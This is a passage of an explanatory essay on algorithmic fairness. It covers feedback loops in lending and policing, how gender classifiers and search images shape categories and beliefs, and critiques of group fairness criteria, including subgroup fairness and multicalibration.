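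Hardt and Mendler-Dünner think the measure could help investigators decide whether a digital platform has too much power over a market. It could also help settle who is responsible for a feedback loop. An auditor might find a growing gap between two groups in scores and repayment rates, but a recession or other lenders could have caused it. A firm with little performative power can't have caused much of it. Researchers have begun to measure this power outside simulations. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) cites a 2024 study of online search by Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt.

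### Five kinds of feedback loop

The term "feedback loop" covers several mechanisms that need different remedies. Baumann and colleagues sorted them into five types by the part of the decision process they affect. The lending examples here are illustrations.

| Type | What a decision changes | Example in lending |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who appears in later data | People in a group that is often refused stop applying |
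| Individual | The person | A loan pays for training that raises the borrower's earnings |
| Feature | A recorded feature | A default lowers the credit score on file |
| Outcome | The outcome being predicted | A high interest rate causes a default |
| Model | Which cases the next model learns from | The bank sees repayment only for people it approved |

The policing urn is mainly a loop of the last type, and a better sampling method can repair it, but that method would not help a borrower whom a high interest rate has pushed into default. Some researchers add another type, strategic behaviour, in which people change their features to get a better decision. For example, a patient who knows that high-risk patients receive extra care might exaggerate their symptoms.

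Feedback loops can also prevent the outcome a system predicts. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that predicts which patients will soon be readmitted and offers those at high risk more support. If the support works, fewer of them return, and their risk scores look too high. A model retrained on these results may then underestimate the risk for patients who get no support. If the support works better for one group than for another, the scores can also fail a calibration test by group, even though they correctly predicted what would have happened without the support.

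Feedback may also help resolve the conflict between fairness criteria, because a performative model can change base rates. If a lender's policies gradually raised the Blues' repayment rate to match the Greens', they would remove the source of the conflict. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) cites a paper on this possibility, subtitled "Escaping the impossibility of group fairness". Whether a real lender could do this depends on how strongly its decisions affect repayment.

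### Evidence from deployed systems

Fybish and Susnjak reviewed 84 works on performative prediction. They report that researchers have demonstrated many proposed solutions only in theory or on synthetic data. They call for studies that compare these solutions in real settings, and for more work on long-term effects, such as whether years of automated hiring would entrench inequality.

Some evidence comes from real decisions. Fybish and Susnjak cite medical research showing that self-fulfilling predictions in resuscitation decisions affect whether patients survive. Baumann cites a 2021 investigation that found the predictions of PredPol and similar systems disproportionately targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods and largely avoided White ones. This finding is consistent with the urn model, but it does not isolate the effect of feedback, since police records could have been skewed before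 anyone installed the software.

De Unánue and Sobrino (2026), in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, describe two public systems with feedback loops built into their design. One selects households in Mexico for social services, and that help changes the household profiles it later processes. The other predicts which HIV patients will drop out of care, and the outreach it prompts becomes part of the medical histories used to train the next model. They criticise research on performative prediction for treating such effects as a technical problem to solve. In their view, every deployed system has these effects, so institutions should keep monitoring and adjusting a system instead of searching for a stable point.

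A randomised trial can measure what a deployed system does to people, and Baumann reports one in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The county helps people facing eviction pay their rent, but has mostly relied on them to apply. Baumann and colleagues built a model that lists about 30 people a week at high risk of homelessness, so that staff can contact them without waiting for an application. In tests on past records, the model identified 28 per cent of the people who became homeless after the existing process had missed them. Those tests did not measure whether contacting these people would have kept them housed. The trial, which began in early 2025, is meant to find out whether the outreach works. Baumann's thesis, approved that June, gives no results from it.

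Such a trial could measure the average effect of a favourable decision on the people who receive it, which Liu and colleagues had to assume. To detect a feedback loop over several rounds of retraining, researchers would also have to follow the data from one version of the model to the next and compare them with data from people the model had not affected. Hospitals can get this comparison data by ignoring the model when caring for some patients, but this may mean withholding help that the model recommends.

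### The group column

In the lending model, decisions change credit scores, but everyone remains Black or White and the two groups keep their shares of the population. Liu and colleagues regard this as an advantage because modelling only how a loan affects a score lets them avoid the delicate question of how race influences everything else about a person. The urn model has two neighbourhoods with fixed borders and no groups of people. Sampling loops can change how many members of a group appear in the data, but not which group anyone belongs to.

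Holding A fixed is sensible for many purposes. A regulator who wants to know whether a lending rule will lower Black borrowers' credit scores over the next two years can reasonably assume that nearly all of them will still be recorded as Black. The models also address part of the critics' complaint, because they show that fairness mathematics can represent a system that changes people's circumstances, including the base rates that the usual criteria take as given.

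The definition of D(θ) allows a modeller to include A among the features that respond to a decision. The model could then represent people whose recorded race changes after an arrest, which some research cited by Hanna and colleagues suggests can happen, by moving them from one value of A to another. But if classification changes what it means to be Black or White, as in what the philosopher Ian Hacking called a looping effect, everyone's value of A might stay the same.

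## How training and deployment can help produce social categories

Critics who say that automated systems "produce" race or gender can be making several different claims, some much harder to establish than others. The table lists four of them from weakest to strongest, with examples from the lender whose applicants are Greens and Blues.

| Claim | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| A system fixes who counts as a member of a category | The lender's software records every applicant as Green or Blue, and other firms copy its records | The labels the system allows, how it assigns them, and what depends on them |
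| It changes what people believe about members | Employers who see the lender's scores start to think of Blues as unreliable | An experiment that shows the system's output to some people, picked at random, and not to others |
| It changes how members act or see themselves | Blues stop applying for loans and come to regard banks as places for Greens | Observation of members over time, with a comparison group that the system did not affect |
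| It creates a grouping that did not exist | Landlords and insurers begin to turn away everyone in the software's lowest band, Green or Blue | Signs that nobody treated these people as a group before, and that institutions or the people themselves now do so because of the system |

The weaker claims don't imply the stronger ones. A form with two boxes can misrecord thousands of people without changing what anyone thinks of men or women. Someone can also accept that a system changes beliefs or conduct but deny that it changes the category. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would say that the category has changed too, while someone who regards sex as a bodily trait would say that what changed is how people treat women and men.

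### Two boxes for gender

Automatic gender recognition software estimates people's gender from photographs or video. Proposed uses include deciding who may enter a building and choosing which advertisement to show. University of Colorado Boulder's *facial recognition software has gender problem* (2019) mentions a Canadian shopping mall that tried choosing advertisements this way, using a camera hidden in a kiosk.

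In *The Misgendering Machines*, Keyes (2018) examined how facial recognition researchers understand gender. The study covered 58 papers from 30 years of research, according to Privacy International's *Facial recognition research erases trans and nonbinary people*. Researchers treated gender as binary more than 90 per cent of the time and as unchangeable more than 70 per cent of the time. In work specifically about gender, they treated it as purely physiological more than 80 per cent of the time.

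These assumptions enter a system during training. Annotators choose a label for each photograph from a list, and the trained program can output only labels from that list. If the only labels are "man" and "woman", the system will mislabel every non-binary person, however well it learns its task. The usual tests will not reveal this, because the test photographs are labelled from the same list. Suppose a test set of 1,000 faces includes 20 non-binary people whom annotators recorded as men or women. A system that reproduces every label will score 100 per cent, with equal error rates for men and women, even though it mislabels those 20 people.

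In *How Computers See Gender*, Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker (2019) studied commercial services that allowed only two genders. They described the effects using two terms from Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star's work on classification. Torque is the strain on people whose lives do not fit the categories institutions apply to them, and residuality is the position of people who fit none of the available categories.

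Annotation can narrow the list of categories even when researchers offer a wider one. For *Online images amplify gender bias*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) paid 6,392 people to label the faces in online pictures as female, male or non-binary. About 2 per cent of the judgements were "non-binary". The researchers set these aside and collected more labels until every face had three judgements of female or male. This was reasonable for their purpose of measuring how internet users perceive the people in pictures, but it left only women and men in the main analysis.

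Labels can also pass from one system to another. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) used several image collections that developers train face software on, some of which had age and gender labels produced by other software. A program trained on such a collection learns from an earlier program which faces to label as women. *How We’ve Taught Algorithms to See Identity* (Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues) studied how image databases define race and gender, because the available data determine what face-analysis systems can do.

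Of the four claims, the one about membership is the best supported, since anyone can check it by reading the list of labels a service returns. It is also the closest to the complaint that records put people in the wrong groups, and adding a third label would partly address it. How serious the problem is depends on how the label is used. A wrong entry in a market researcher's spreadsheet does little harm to the person it describes. But Privacy International points to systems that send alerts or grant access to spaces such as airports. If one of these relies on a gender label, staff will treat the person according to the label the software returned.

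### Identities inferred from clicks

Advertising platforms often have to categorise people without a photograph or a form. In a 2011 article, John Cheney-Lippold described how marketing companies infer categories such as gender from the websites people visit. Suppose a platform first treats a visitor as equally likely to be a man or a woman. The visitor opens a motoring site that attracts three men for every woman, so the odds that the visitor is male become 3 to 1, a 75 per cent chance. The visitor then opens a recipe site that attracts six women for every man. If the two visits are otherwise unrelated, the odds that the visitor is male fall to 3 to 6, which means a 67 per cent chance that the visitor is female.

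The platform classifies visitors as male if they browse like the people it already counts as male. If those people change their habits, the rule for membership automatically changes too. Cheney-Lippold concluded that such companies construct categories as well as sorting people into them. This is true of the category in the platform's database, but it is less clear that the classification affects gender anywhere else, because most visitors never learn what the platform has inferred and everyone they know still sees them as men or women, as before.

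The inference could still affect people through what the platform offers them. Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022), in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, cite research that found Facebook's job advertisements disproportionately suggested jobs such as nurse or secretary to women and jobs such as janitor or taxi driver to men. If such advertisements affect who applies, they help keep some jobs female and others male.

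### What search results do to beliefs

In their own experiments, Vlasceanu and Amodio showed 130 Americans pages of image search results for four little-known jobs: chandler, draper, peruker and lapidary. For each participant, they randomly chose which jobs' results showed nine men for every woman and which showed equal numbers of men and women. These ratios were realistic, since a Google image search for "person" returned about 90 per cent men in Hungary and Turkey, and about 50 per cent in Iceland and Finland.

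Participants judged a woman more likely than a man to hold the job 58 per cent of the time after seeing the balanced pictures, and 31 per cent of the time after seeing the male-dominated ones. They then chose between a male and a female applicant, and picked the woman about 25 percentage points more often if they had seen the balanced pictures.

Most of the difference in beliefs came from the balanced pictures. Participants had assumed that people in these jobs were men. Seeing equal numbers of men and women reversed that assumption, while seeing nine men for every woman left it roughly unchanged. In a further experiment with 137 people, male-dominated pictures did strengthen the association with men, but pictures with seven women for every three men moved beliefs about three times as far in the other direction.

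Participants in these experiments had few existing beliefs about perukers to limit the influence of a single page of pictures. Effects on familiar jobs seem to be smaller. *Representativeness and face-ism* cites a 2015 study by Kay in which image results shifted people's perceptions of the gender balance in occupations by about 7 per cent.

Guilbeault and colleagues tested familiar jobs in a 2024 study. Each of 423 Americans looked up 22 occupations from a set of 54 in science, technology and the arts. Some searched for pictures and others for news text, while a control group looked up unrelated things such as apples and guitars. Everyone then rated how strongly they associated each occupation with women or men, on a scale from −1 (women) to 1 (men). On average, ratings from people who had searched for pictures were 0.06 further from zero than those from either other group. The difference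 was much larger for some occupations, such as "model", which had an average rating of −0.32 among people who had read text and −0.62 among those who had looked at pictures.

An average of 0.06 is small, but the images also overstated the share of men. Across 685 occupations, the average score on the same scale was 0.15 in Google's images and 0.08 in official employment figures, or about 57.5 and 54 per cent men. The images therefore moved people's beliefs towards a workforce more male than the real one, whereas accurate images would have corrected those beliefs.

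In their 2025 study, Guilbeault and colleagues found that women appeared younger than men in nearly 1.4 million online images and videos, although American census figures show no systematic age difference between working women and men. In an experiment with 459 people, those who found and uploaded a picture of a woman in a given job estimated the average age in that job to be 5.46 years lower than did those who uploaded a picture of a man.

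The study's headline figure probably overstates the pictures' effect, because participants chose the pictures, and someone who already imagined a young woman in the job may have picked one to match. A comparison with the control group, who saw no pictures of the jobs, gives a more cautious figure. Control participants who thought of a job as mostly female estimated the average age of its workers to be 2.15 years lower than those who thought of it as mostly male. This gap was 0.84 years wider among participants who had searched for pictures.

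These experiments give the claim about beliefs good support, but they all concern gender and jobs, and nearly all the measurements were taken within minutes. The 2024 study tested people again after three days and found that those who had searched for pictures still unconsciously associated men with science more strongly than the control group did. The researchers call this result only suggestive because scores on the test were less stable than people's stated opinions.

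Vlasceanu and Amodio propose a cycle in which unequal societies produce skewed search results, which in turn sustain inequality. They found that more unequal societies had more men in the first 100 results for "person", first across 37 countries and then across 52 countries three months later. This correlation supports the first half of the cycle but doesn't establish that inequality causes the skew. The evidence for the second half comes from experiments in a survey rather than a labour market. To observe the whole cycle, researchers would have to follow beliefs and hiring in a country after its search results changed.

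### Language models that speak for a group

Some companies now sell simulated research participants, language models that answer questions in the character of, say, a Black woman or a person in their twenties. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) tested whether such answers resemble those of real people. The study involved 3,200 human participants and 16 American identities, defined by race, gender, age or disability, or by race and gender together. The researchers compared what members of a group wrote, what outsiders wrote when speaking about or imitating them, and what four language models wrote when told to speak as a member.

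One question asked what it is like to have a given identity in American society today. The researchers tested four models with six measures of similarity, which gave 24 comparisons per identity. When the models were prompted to answer as White people, their answers were significantly closer to those of people outside the group than to those of its members in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The same was true in 18 comparisons for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. GPT-4's answer about immigration, written as someone with impaired vision, mentioned being unable to see the crowds at the border. The problem did not appear in more constrained tasks, such as explaining whether a message was offensive.

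The training data explains this pattern. Online text rarely records who wrote it, so a model learns about a group mainly from passages that name the group, and outsiders write many of those. Using a name in the instructions helped. Models told to speak as "Darnell Pierre" usually came closer to what Black men wrote than models told to speak as "a Black man".

The models' answers also varied less than people's on nearly every measure. When the researchers sorted the answers to each question into five options, 100 answers from either GPT model tended to cover only three. Many of the answers written as a non-binary person described other people ignoring their pronouns, whereas one human participant explained that he uses both "he" and "they".

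Wang and colleagues attribute the uniformity of models' answers to training that rewards models for producing likely text. This explanation is incomplete, because cross-entropy, the usual measure of error in training, is lowest when a model's probabilities match the real frequencies. If 70 per cent of texts give one answer and 30 per cent another, the expected error is −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1−q), where q is the probability the model assigns to the more common answer. This is smallest when q is 0.7, so an ideal model would still give the less common answer 30 per cent of the time. Developers tune chat models further after this stage, and Wang and colleagues suspect that such tuning made the GPT models especially uniform.

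All four models date from 2023, so the figures do not describe current models. The study also measured what the models wrote, not how it affected readers. It is relevant to the claim about beliefs only if companies or researchers act on simulated answers as if group members had given them. A firm that did this when designing products for blind people would be relying on what sighted people imagine about blindness.

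In the part of the 2025 study that used ChatGPT, Guilbeault and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write nearly 40,000 résumés in June 2024. Applicants with women's names were 1.6 years younger and had 0.92 fewer years of relevant experience than those with men's names in the same occupations. When the model then scored the résumés, it gave higher marks to older applicants, especially older men. An employer who used it for screening would be acting on these assumptions, but the study again did not test whether people who read such résumés come to share them.

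### Hacking's looping effect

The philosopher Ian Hacking argued that classifying people differs from classifying things because people can find out how others classify them and respond. A quark behaves the same way whatever physicists call it. In *Technohybridism*, Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026) summarize Hacking's argument as the view that classifying people changes them, and they in turn change the classification.

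Hacking's best-known case is multiple personality. As the diagnosis spread in the United States in the 1970s and 1980s, patients learned from therapists, books and television how someone with the condition behaves. They began to report many more personalities than the two or three typical of earlier cases. Clinicians revised their description of the condition to match these reports, and the new description shaped what later patients expected of themselves.

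A loop in lending could work similarly. Suppose a lender scores most Blues as poor risks. Blues hear about this and turn to savings clubs run by their neighbours. After some years, few of them have any banking history, so the lender stops describing Blues as people who default and starts describing them as people who avoid banks. It markets prepaid cards to them, and young Blues grow up thinking of mortgages as something for Greens. Both the people and the description have changed. In an ordinary feedback loop, the lender's decisions would raise or lower the Blues' repayment rate without changing what it means to be Blue.

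To show that a system had started such a loop, researchers would have to find people in the category who knew of the classification or felt its effects, follow them for years, and rule out other causes. Liapis and Panagopoulos, who study how machine-written text changes language, likewise say that researchers in their field must distinguish changes caused by machines from those that would have happened anyway.

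The evidence so far is limited. Liapis and Panagopoulos cite an experiment in which an AI system's writing suggestions moved Indian participants' writing towards Western styles. This changed how members of a group acted, but most studies of this kind cover single sessions or small samples, and a person can accept a suggested phrase without feeling any less Indian. The research on arrests and self-reported race that Hanna and colleagues cite comes closer to showing a change in how people see themselves, but police and courts did the classifying. The University of Colorado Boulder reports Scheuerman's warning that gender recognition may reinforce stereotypes about how people should look if they want software to recognise them as a man or a woman. Testing this prediction would require observing how people dress where such software is in use.

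### Butler's performativity

Hacking's account begins with people who already exist and then respond to a label. Judith Butler's theory of gender, published in 1990, goes further. It uses an idea from the philosophy of language, that some words do things instead of describing them. When a registrar pronounces a couple married, the words create the marriage, and they work because earlier registrars have used the same words in the same way.

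Butler argues that people create the impression of an inner gender by repeating certain ways of dressing, gesturing and speaking, under pressure from norms about how men and women behave. Most people instead take these acts as signs of a gender the person already has. Each act follows earlier ones, which Butler compares to citing a source. In this theory, people cannot choose a new gender each day, because others punish those who depart from the norms.

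"Performative" therefore has a broader meaning here than in performative prediction, where a prediction changes the outcome it predicts. In *Rethinking Bias and Fairness in AI Through the Lens of Gender Studies*, Nino and Lisi apply Butler's meaning to machine learning, using COMPAS as their example. They conclude that fairness research should treat gender as a process and not as a feature of an individual. On this view, a face classifier is part of the practice that makes people men and women.

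If every act of recognising someone's gender helps to produce gender, then both a classifier and a receptionist who says "sir" help to produce it. The theory gives a reason to look at what classifiers do, but no way to tell how much a classifier adds to what people were already doing. Only observation could show whether a classifier used in ten thousand shops adds a great deal, by applying one standard everywhere, or almost nothing.

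### Hiring tools and the "ideal candidate"

Drage and Mackereth (2022), in *Does AI Debias Recruitment?*, use Butler's theory to argue that hiring software helps produce the "ideal candidate" it is supposed to find. They discuss HireVue, Retorio and myInterview, three companies whose products assess video interviews or transcripts. By then, HireVue had stopped analysing video and relied on keywords.

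In Drage and Mackereth's account, the employer tells the vendor which traits good employees have, and the software compares each applicant's words, expressions or movements with that profile. Applicants try to learn what scores well, and some universities have begun to train students for these interviews. The software thus produces some of the behaviour it is supposed to observe. Drage and Mackereth also cite the media scholar Wendy Chun's point that when a model's training data are sexist, people will count its predictions as correct only if they are sexist too. An employer who measures the software against the existing workforce will therefore conclude that the best applicants are those who resemble current employees.

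People interpret the same behaviour differently depending on a person's race and gender. Drage and Mackereth argue that ideas about race and gender already shape which traits employers want and how they recognise those traits. Removing race and gender from the data would therefore leave much of their influence in place. Retorio says that it compares average personality scores between groups and would adjust for any significant difference, which is close to demographic parity. Such an adjustment could equalise the averages while the software still rewarded one way of speaking in every group.

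The evidence for these claims comes from marketing. Drage and Mackereth searched the companies' websites (599 pages for Retorio, 579 for HireVue and 97 for myInterview) and nine white papers for the words "bias", "diversity", "race" and "gender", then analysed the passages they found. They say they did not study how the tools work, since most of the algorithms are secret. Their method is well suited to showing what vendors promise and how they think about race, but it cannot show how a tool scores anyone or what applicants do in response.

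Drage and Mackereth report two tests by journalists. MIT Technology Review found that an applicant's personality results from myInterview changed with the language of the test. In 2021, Bavarian Broadcasting in Munich found that an actor's personality scores from Retorio changed when she put on glasses or a headscarf. A bookshelf in the background raised another person's conscientiousness score. Drage and Mackereth acknowledge that the Munich test did not establish racial bias. It does suggest that applicants can improve their scores through things unrelated to personality, which they could learn to supply.

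Drage and Mackereth also appeal to the physicist and feminist theorist Karen Barad, who argues from quantum experiments that observers cannot be separated from what they observe. Those experiments are not evidence about job interviews. The claim that hiring software changes applicants needs evidence about applicants, and coaching by universities is only initial evidence. People prepared for interviews before such software existed, and someone who learns to smile at a camera for twenty minutes may be unchanged afterwards. Researchers could learn more by telling randomly chosen applicants that software will assess them and the rest that a person will, then comparing how the two groups behave and how they describe themselves months later.

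### Detecting a dangerous protest

Drage and Frabetti (2023), in *The Performativity of AI-powered Event Detection*, make a similar argument about software that detects events as they happen and sends alerts to clients. They discuss Geofeedia and Dataminr, two companies that claim to predict or recognise dangerous protests. In their view, what counts as dangerous depends partly on the thresholds that the companies and their stakeholders set for what is normal, what makes sense and what is certain enough to report. The companies and stakeholders set these thresholds to sell information that clients can act on. Drage and Frabetti argue that this process creates a "racialized protest", in which the supposed threat is tied to the race of the participants.

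The choice of threshold can change how many protests are labeled dangerous. Suppose a service sends an alert about a "dangerous" protest whenever a gathering attracts more than 50 online posts an hour, and 30 of the 100 gatherings in a city that year exceed that threshold. If the company raised the threshold to 200 posts, perhaps only 5 would exceed it, and the number of "dangerous" protests would fall by 25 although the crowds were the same. An alert might also bring police officers whose arrival starts a confrontation, and the company could then count the alert as a correct prediction.

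Drage and Frabetti do not think that removing bias would solve the problem. For example, a company could equalise its alert rates for Black and White neighbourhoods and still decide what counts as a dangerous protest. Their article develops a theoretical framework but does not measure the effects of alerts. Researchers could study whether alerts change how police see a crowd, or how protesters see themselves, by comparing similar gatherings just above and just below the alert threshold.

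### Groupings with no name

In 2022 the legal scholar Sandra Wachter drew attention to groups that companies use to decide what to offer people and at what price, but that no discrimination law protects. Some have familiar names, such as dog owners or sad teenagers. Others are unnamed groups of people who share a pattern of clicks or electronic signals. The applicants whom pymetrics never recommended for any job are a group of the second kind.

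Software can create sets of people, for example by dividing a million customers into 40 clusters. But a social category is more than a set, because its meaning depends on how a society treats its members. A cluster does not become a social category if one company uses it only to show its members a slightly different advertisement and deletes it the next day. It would start to become one if insurers and landlords bought the label and acted on it, or if people discovered that they were in it and began to compare experiences.

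The term "subprime borrower" came from lenders' own grading of risk, and no one belonged to the group before lenders began to grade people in this way. Banks, regulators and newspapers now all use the term, and being subprime affects what a person pays for a car or a house. The example shows that a scoring practice can create a category that people other than lenders come to use. It does not show that this happens often, or that software was necessary, since a clerk with a points table could have sorted borrowers the same way.

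The "ideal candidate" is a weaker example, because employers had ideas about the right sort of applicant long before they had software. For groups defined by clicks or signals, most of the missing evidence concerns what happens after a system sorts people into them. Wachter argues that such groups can be treated badly and have no legal protection, which matters whether or not people ever recognise them as categories.

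### What performative prediction leaves out

Performative prediction is the area of machine learning that comes closest to describing these processes. Two of its developers, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, write that Hacking's looping effect occurs in applications of machine learning but "is not adequately captured in our formalism".

They do not explain why in detail, but the notation suggests a reason. D(θ), the pattern of data that results from using a model, covers only features and outcomes that the modeller listed beforehand. In the savings club example, D(θ) could represent Blues closing their bank accounts, because that changes the value of a feature. It has no natural way to represent a change in how the lender describes Blues, from people who default to people who avoid banks, or a change in what young Blues think being Blue means.

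A modeller could partly close the gap by making the list of groups one of the lender's choices and letting people respond to it. The model might then show what happens when a form adds a third gender or a lender adds a risk band. But the modeller would still have to list in advance every category that might emerge, and a psychiatrist in 1960 could not have listed the forms that multiple personality would take by 1985.

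## The argument against mathematical fairness definitions, step by step

Critics of the fairness criteria seldom set out their case as a formal argument. Birhane (2021), in *Automating Ambiguity*, for instance, denies that bias is a deviation from a "correct" description and treats machine learning as a practice that alters the social fabric. Claims like these suggest an argument with four premises:

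1. A group fairness criterion takes each person's recorded group, A, as an input.
2. Building and using an automated system can help to produce A, or change what belonging to a group means.
3. A system that does this can wrong people even if it leaves no disparity between groups.
4. A test that gives the same result whether or not a wrong has occurred cannot detect that wrong.

Critics conclude that group criteria cannot capture the wrong of making or remaking a social category. The argument is missing a premise, that a criterion would give the same result whether or not a system had remade a category. To support that premise, critics need an example of two systems that produce identical figures although only one has changed how people are grouped.

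### Incomplete, misleading or useless

People can mean three things when they say that the criteria fail. They may mean that the criteria are incomplete, so a system can satisfy all of them and still cause this wrong, or that the criteria are misleading, because people who see a good result believe that nothing is wrong. They may also mean that institutions should stop using the criteria.

Showing that the fairness criteria are incomplete does not show that they mislead people or should be dropped. Critics who say that the criteria mislead need evidence about how people read audits, and critics who want to drop them need to compare what happens with and without them. For example, a smoke alarm cannot detect carbon monoxide, but it misleads only if people assume that the air is safe whenever the alarm is quiet, which depends on what the packaging says and what buyers know. The alarm is still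 worth keeping because houses catch fire.

### A gender classifier with no errors

Suppose a company tests a gender classifier on 1,000 people, of whom 480 are women, 480 are men and 40 are neither. The classifier and the annotators who prepared the test can use only the labels "woman" and "man", and they label the same 20 of those 40 people as women and the other 20 as men.

| | Labelled woman | Labelled man | Errors the audit finds | Actual errors |
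|---|---|---|---|---|
| 480 women | 480 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 480 men | 0 | 480 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 people who are neither | 20 | 20 | 0 | 40 |

The audit compares 500 people recorded as women with 500 recorded as men and finds no errors in either group, but the program misclassified 4 per cent of these people, including everyone who is neither a woman nor a man.

Adding a third gender label to the test would expose the problem, because the error rate would be zero for women and men and 100 per cent for everyone else. The example is therefore about a group that the records leave out. It supports the complaint that auditors measure groups badly, but not the claim that the program has changed anyone's gender or what gender means.

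Kong (2022), in *Are “Intersectionally Fair” AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?*, discusses the body scanners at American airports. The operator has to select "male" or "female" before the machine compares a passenger's shape with the norm for that sex. Sasha Costanza-Chock, a nonbinary scholar whom Kong quotes, expects an alert whichever button the operator presses. Because the scanner records nobody as nonbinary, a regulator could not use its records to compare false alarms for nonbinary passengers with those for women and men. Kong concludes that deciding which characteristics are relevant is political, since a computer cannot calculate the relevance of a category that nobody has recorded.

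### Two hiring systems with the same table

Suppose employers in two cities, Easton and Weston, use hiring software, and all the records in both cities are accurate. Each city has 1,000 applicants, and the two cities have identical figures.

| | Greens | Blues |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 500 | 500 |
| Suited to the job | 250 | 250 |
| Suited and hired | 200 | 200 |
| Unsuited but hired | 50 | 50 |

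Both systems hire half of each group. In each group, they hire 80 per cent of the suitable applicants and 20 per cent of the unsuitable ones, and 80 per cent of the people they hire are suitable. They therefore satisfy demographic parity, equalised odds and predictive parity.

In Easton, people thought of themselves as Greens or Blues long before the software arrived. In Weston, 100 of the people now recorded as Greens used to belong to a third community, the Teals. The software's form offered only "Green" and "Blue". Employers copied its records, then landlords and schools did too, and after ten years the former Teals called themselves Greens. Weston's records are accurate because they match what people now say about themselves, but the former Teals say they are Greens partly because of the software.

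Anything an auditor calculates from group, outcome and decision alone will be the same in both cities. Hardt and colleagues used a similar argument to show that such tests cannot distinguish profiling by ancestry from lending by wealth. Their two cases differed in what caused the decisions, whereas Easton and Weston differ in what caused the groups.

The example supplies the missing step in the argument by showing that a criterion can miss a change in the groups even when the records are perfect. It does not show that the change was wrong, as communities sometimes merge because their members want to.

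### Criteria that cover many groups

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann complain that the field has argued at length about what equality between groups requires but very little about what a group is. Hanna and colleagues observe that most fairness frameworks refer to social groups that someone has to encode in the data. One reply is that newer criteria do not rely on a short list of groups.

These criteria respond to the problem described in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017), which is named after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party. Suppose a population has equal numbers of Black men, Black women, White men and White women, and a system accepts only the Black men and the White women. It accepts half of each race and half of each sex, so it satisfies demographic parity for race and for sex, yet it rejects every Black woman and every White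 man.

Real systems can have less extreme versions of this fault. Kong cites a test of face-analysis software from three companies, in which error rates ranged from 20.8 to 34.7 per cent for women with darker skin and were no higher than 0.3 per cent for White men. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites research in which common methods for making systems fairer often satisfied a fairness criterion for each attribute separately but violated it substantially for combinations of attributes.

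Kearns and colleagues propose subgroup fairness, which applies a criterion to every group that a chosen type of rule can pick out using the protected attributes. For demographic parity, the condition for every such group g is

P(g) × |P(D=1) − P(D=1 | g)| ≤ γ.

P(g) is the group's share of the population, the middle term is the gap between the group's approval rate and the overall rate, and γ is the tolerance. Finding the group with the largest violation is very hard in the worst case, but ordinary learning methods can often do it. Kearns and colleagues used such methods to approximately equalise false positive rates across a very large collection of groups, defined by combinations of 18 protected attributes in a dataset on communities and crime.

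Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues developed a similar idea for calibration in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017). Suppose 100 people in a poor district apply for loans. Forty of them have a 90 per cent chance of repaying and 60 have a 15 per cent chance, so the average chance is 45 per cent. A lender that gives all 100 a score of 0.45 is perfectly calibrated for the district, but it will turn away the 40 people who are likely to repay.

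Multicalibration is meant to prevent this. It requires scores to be calibrated, within a small tolerance, for every sufficiently large group that a chosen class of computations can identify from the data. If a simple rule such as "lives in the district and has kept the same job for five years" picks out the 40 good risks, the lender has to score them at about 0.9. The training method repeatedly finds a group whose scores are off and corrects them. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that this method can adjust any existing predictor without making it less accurate.

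Multicalibration weakens the premise that fairness criteria take A as an input, because the groups it protects need not be defined by race or sex. But a group still has to be identifiable from the recorded features, and someone has to choose the class of computations used to identify groups. The method also takes outcomes as given. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues say they address discrimination that arises while a system learns from data, not bias already in the data. If the applicants in Easton and Weston also had identical features, a multicalibrated score could be the same in both cities.

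Other criteria don't use groups. Individual fairness requires that similar people receive similar decisions, and Ferrara notes that the main difficulty is defining "similar". Maxmin fairness avoids that difficulty by giving priority to the most disadvantaged individuals, an idea inspired by the philosopher John Rawls. The premise about A is false for both, so the argument as stated applies only to criteria that compare groups. A broader version might still apply to them, since neither depends on how people came to be classified.

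### Where to stop dividing people

Kong argues that extending the criteria to more and more groups leads to a dilemma. If auditors try to cover every combination of attributes, the number of groups grows without limit. Thirty yes-or-no attributes define more than a billion groups (2³⁰), or about three for every person in the United States, so most would be empty. Kearns and colleagues also rule out covering every possible set of people, because one such set consists of exactly the people the system gets wrong. For the same reason, no imperfect score can be calibrated for every set.

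If auditors stop dividing people into smaller groups, they have to justify where they stop. Subgroup fairness and multicalibration cover only groups that are large enough and that an algorithm can find. Kong objects that some people may be rare in the data because of the very oppression an audit should detect.

The formula for subgroup fairness shows how this can happen, because it multiplies each group's gap by the group's share of the population. Suppose the company adds a third label to its test of the gender classifier and applies the same formula to error rates. The classifier mislabels all 40 people who are neither women nor men, so their error rate is 100 per cent, compared with 4 per cent overall, a gap of 96 points. But they make up only 4 per cent of the population, so the formula gives 0.04 × 0.96, or about 0.038. The classifier would therefore pass with a tolerance of 0.05.

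Auditors could instead consider only the attributes that the law protects. Kong replies that laws change, and that protection for sexual orientation and gender identity is fairly recent. In one of Kong's examples, Asian men with work visas and East Coast degrees do well at a company, while Asian men with US citizenship and West Coast degrees do badly. The company's hiring software learns to prefer the first group. This might be a coincidence or a pattern that calls for protection, and auditors cannot tell which from the figures alone.

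The dilemma is less damaging than it first appears, because a choice of groups is arbitrary only if nobody can give a good reason for it. The way employers have treated Black women is a good reason to check how hiring software affects them. There is no comparable reason to check how it affects people whose phone numbers end in 7. Kong's argument shows only that the reason for choosing a group has to come from outside the mathematics.

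### How much one system contributes

The evidence that automated systems help produce social categories is uneven. Experiments show effects on beliefs more clearly than effects on category membership. A historical objection is that governments and courts had largely produced these categories long before software existed.

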